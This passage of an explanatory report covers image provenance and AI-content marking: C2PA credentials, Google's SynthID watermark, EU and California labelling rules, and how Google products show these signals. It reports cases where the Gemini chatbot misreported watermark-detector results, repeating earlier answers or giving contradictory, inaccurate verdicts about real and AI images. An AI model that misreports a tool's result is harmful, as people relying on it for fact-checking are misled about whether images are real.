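Golaszewski and colleagues accept that C2PA wasn't designed to decide what is real, though they say some promotional material has suggested otherwise. Its limited purpose doesn't excuse revoked certificates or contradictory validators, which affect whether people can rely on the record at all. It is a better defence against the demand that the hash cover the whole file, which C2PA never promised. The researchers would protect private information with additional signatures instead of leaving parts of the file out of the hash.

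A false camera location hardly matters for a Gemini image, but a stolen Google signing key would be serious because validators that skip the revocation check could keep accepting forgeries. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. They note that the Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA version 2.3 incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

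### Legal demands for both layers

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. The Act leaves the choice of technique open. In June, SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) reported the EU's final code of practice, which is more specific. According to IPTC (2026), the code calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging optional. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits its description of signed metadata.

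The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when their AI systems transform an image. They also agree to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to keep standard provenance data from January 2027 where that is technically feasible, according to Young and colleagues. The law also calls for AI marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which the researchers consider beyond current technology. If platforms comply, Ben's original lighthouse picture could keep its manifest when he uploads it, but a screenshot of the picture still wouldn't contain the manifest.

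## How Google reports the signals to users, and how those reports go wrong

Most people see a label or a short answer in a Google product rather than opening a manifest or running a watermark detector themselves. The products don't all read the same signals. The table shows what was available in late 2026.

| Where | Signal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "About this image" in Search | Content Credentials and IPTC metadata | Content Credentials since November 2024 |
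| "How this was made" in Google Photos | Content Credentials | On Android and iPhones, not on the web |
| Gemini app | SynthID | Since November 2025 |
| Gemini app | Content Credentials | Since May 2026, though not yet in the iPhone app in August |
| Search, through Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search | SynthID | Since May 2026 |
| Chrome | SynthID | Announced in May 2026, working by October |
| Search and Chrome, when a user asks about an image | Content Credentials | Promised in May 2026, launch unconfirmed |
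| SynthID Detector website | SynthID | For early testers from May 2025, for everyone from October 2026 |

On 19 May 2026, Google said that Content Credentials checks would come to Search and Chrome "in the coming months". In October, Google DeepMind described only SynthID checks in those products, on a page about SynthID. Given the page's topic, the omission is only weak evidence that the Content Credentials checks had not launched, but there is no firm evidence that they have.

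### Labels in Search and Google Photos

People can open the "About this image" panel from a picture in Search, Lens or Circle to Search. It shows when Google first found a similar image and which other sites have used it. A section called "How the image was made or edited" may also show that a camera captured the picture or that AI generated it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New* (2024), Google may use C2PA data here if the signer has adopted version 2.1 or later and has a certificate from an authority on the C2PA Trust List.

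The panel can also take details from unsigned IPTC metadata, and Google's *Learn more about an image* warns that people can change these details. An "Info from" line shows who "confirmed" the details. "Confirmed" is slightly too strong, since a valid signature doesn't make a statement true. If a genuine flood photo were posted with the wrong town's name, the dates and earlier uses in the panel would be more helpful than either signal.

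In Google Photos, the user opens a picture, taps "More" and "About", and scrolls to "How this was made". This section summarises the manifest with labels such as these:

- "Media captured with a camera" appears on an ordinary Pixel 10 photo.
- "Edited with AI tools" appears after an edit in which generative AI created new pixels, as Magic Eraser does.
- "May have been edited by AI tools" means that another company's app recorded an edit but not whether it used AI.
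- "Edited with non-AI tools" covers edits such as crops and rotations.

A line such as "Info by Google LLC" names the signer. If there are several signers, Google Photos lists the most recent first. The labels are brief, so removing a stranger from a beach and removing a weapon from a crime scene would both appear as "Edited with AI tools".

Google lists three kinds of error. "Incorrectly modified" means somebody changed the file or its history without updating the credentials. Ben's cropped lighthouse image could produce this error if his editor copied the old manifest into the new file, even though he did nothing dishonest. "Incompatible or unsupported" can appear on good credentials that use the wrong version of the format or are stored on a server. "Unrecognized" usually points to a bug in the app that wrote the credentials.

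Photos doesn't report the SynthID watermark in this section. Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* says SynthID will show up in Search and Lens. If a file has only IPTC metadata, Photos may show a separate "AI info" section.

### Asking Gemini about an image

Since 20 November 2025, people have been able to upload an image to the Gemini app and ask, for example, "Is this AI-generated?" Gemini checks for SynthID and, as Google put it at the launch, uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. This is convenient, but users get the detector's result only as a language model describes it.

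According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, as of August 2026 users have to sign in, can check one file at a time, and get about ten image checks in any 24 hours. Google advises cropping screenshots tightly around the picture. A positive result means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image. Gemini may also call a result unclear, for instance because the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or the edit was probably too small.

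If the file has Content Credentials, Gemini summarises its origin, its edits and any use of AI, much as Photos does. But Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the format, whereas Gemini supports 2.2 and later. A file with version 2.3 credentials could therefore pass in Gemini but produce an error in Photos, and a file with version 2.1 credentials could pass in Photos but produce an error in Gemini. Gemini also may not trust credentials from products outside C2PA's list of conforming products.

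### The SynthID Detector and other companies' watermarks

The SynthID Detector is a website that checks only for the watermark. Google opened it to everyone in October 2026, after more than a year of tests with journalists and researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone to check for AI-made media*, reported that it recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, promised in May to adopt SynthID but was not on the October list.

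*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists the site's two possible results as "Watermark detected" and "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, the site also marks the segments that contain a watermark. For images, it reports only whether there is a watermark, so a user can't tell whether AI made the whole picture or changed only part of it. The wording of Google's sample result, that the file "was made or edited with Google AI", covers both possibilities.

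The result can depend on which tool checks the image. In August the Gemini app recognised only Google's own watermarks, so an image from ChatGPT could get a negative result there even though it contained SynthID. In a small test in July, eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) found that Gemini missed a ChatGPT image. OpenAI's own checker, Verify, missed images from Gemini and a screenshot of a ChatGPT image whose original file it had recognised.

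A picture that circulated in September showed the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced the picture's SynthID watermark to OpenAI's tools. Meta and TikTok use their own watermarks and have separate public detectors, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight (2026).

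Google's figures show how quickly the system has grown:

| Date | Marked with SynthID | Checks by users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 20 billion items | Gemini app check launched |
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion images and videos | 50 million so far, in the Gemini app |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion images and videos | Over one million a day in Gemini, Search and Chrome |

Between May and October, Google therefore added the watermark to very roughly 500 images and videos for every check that anyone made.

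### The optional visible badge

In August 2026, Search Engine Journal reported a Gemini setting that lets users remove the visible AI mark from their pictures, leaving only the two hidden signals.

There is a reasonable case for the setting that removes the badge. Anyone who wants to deceive people can crop the badge out anyway, and it is a nuisance to a shop owner who wants a clean picture for a poster. The hidden signals also provide better evidence than the badge does.

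But the hidden signals help only if somebody checks them, and judging by Google's own figures, people seem to check very few images. Platforms could label the images instead, but they often don't. A badge also stays visible in a screenshot. And some misleading pictures come from people who might not bother to crop out a badge. For example, someone might make a fake arrest photo as a joke for friends, who share it until it reaches people who don't know it's a joke.

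The objection is strongest for realistic pictures of real people and news events. Google favours prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. That is a good reason to keep the badge on those pictures and make it optional on the rest.

### Why "no watermark" does not mean "not AI"

Google's help page for Gemini says that if the app finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. This claim is too strong, because the same page says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations and that some edits are too small to mark. By contrast, the FAQ for the SynthID Detector says, according to Rijo, that a negative result means the detector found no confident signal, which doesn't entirely rule out AI.

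An AI image can come back negative for several reasons:

- Its generator doesn't use SynthID, as with Meta's models.
- Somebody made it before the company adopted SynthID, which for OpenAI was May 2026.
- The tool doesn't recognise that company's watermarks.
- Compression, heavy editing or a deliberate attack has destroyed the watermark.
- The picture was too plain, or the edit too small, to hold one.

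An image can lose the signal without editing software. EBU Spotlight reported that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image when somebody photographed it on a screen.

Gemini always adds the watermark, so an unaltered download from the Gemini app should normally test positive. A negative result is therefore some evidence that an image is not an unaltered Gemini download. It is much weaker evidence that a blurry copy passed through several group chats did not come from Gemini, and almost no evidence about whether another company's AI made the picture.

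### False and contradictory reports

A check can seem wrong for three reasons. The detector may have wrongly detected a watermark in an unmarked image. It may have correctly detected a watermark that a minor AI edit left in a genuine photograph. Or the chatbot may have misreported the detector's correct result.

Schenk's *Warning*, from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes the clearest example of a chatbot error. In July 2026, Schenk tested Gemini with a robot picture it had made, a real photo of a person, and a short video of each. In each of four separate chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a file of the opposite kind and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer all four times, so it cleared the AI image if the real photo came first and flagged the real photo if the AI image came first.

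Several colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. The testers knew where every file came from, so they knew for certain which answers were wrong. The order of the uploads determined the error, so the fault was probably in how Gemini passed on the results, not in the watermark detector. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

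An earlier case is harder to explain. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. For *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), journalists at The Intercept gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified the first two. It said Noem's version appeared to be the original.

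The Intercept published a story based on this answer. Google then said it couldn't reproduce the result, so the journalists tried again. This time Gemini's answer didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described the crying woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, a third attempt produced the answer that a SynthID analysis showed the image was not made with Google AI.

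The second answer was clearly a chatbot error, since it ignored the request to use SynthID and described the wrong expression. The first and third both cited SynthID but contradicted each other. A detector should normally give the same file the same score each time, so unless Google changed the detector in between, Gemini probably misreported one of the results. Someone used Google's AI on the picture if the first answer was correct, and may have used another company's tool if the third was.

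The public had no separate detector at the time, so The Intercept couldn't settle the question. It sent Google the files and details of its queries, though it hadn't saved the exact wording of the first prompt. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy, but later had nothing to add. Nobody disputed that the picture was doctored, and only the claim about Google's AI depended on Gemini.

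In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The problem may lie in the detector itself, which Google updated after the investigation.

The update suggests that something was wrong, but it doesn't prove that all five pictures were free of AI. An assistant could have used an AI tool to tidy the background before sending a photo to the politician, who would then in good faith deny using AI. The detector's result would be correct, though most people would still call the photo real. Full Fact's description of the images as "apparently real" is suitably cautious. The best way to settle such a case would be to compare the posted picture with the original camera file and check any surviving manifest for a record of the edits.

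#### The fake McConnell photograph

Watermark checks have also exposed fakes. In July 2026 a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. McConnell had been in hospital in June and had made few public appearances since, so the picture was believable. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes reported that the picture was AI-generated, after finding a SynthID watermark. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

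The Next Web and eWeek both describe the watermark as Google's, but neither names the model that made the picture. OpenAI had adopted SynthID two months earlier, so the watermark alone doesn't prove that the picture came from Gemini, though this hardly mattered for debunking it.

#### A million checks a day

Even a very accurate detector would produce some false alarms at Google's scale. As a hypothetical example, suppose people check one million images a day, half of them have no watermark, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those:

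500,000 × 0.001 = 500 false alarms a day

That is more than 180,000 a year. A user can still be fairly confident in a positive result because so many of the images have real watermarks, even though Google can be certain that some users are getting false positives.

The true number could be much lower. The 0.1% rate comes from DeepMind's test of the partner variant. Google has published no rate for the public detector, and its FAQ says only that false alarms are very rare. If the rate were 0.001%, the same calculation would give five false alarms a day.

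But false alarms may do more harm than one would expect from their number. People tend to check pictures they are already arguing about, and everyone who uploads the same file should normally get the same result. A single mistake about a viral photo could therefore convince thousands of people who each checked it themselves that a real event never happened.
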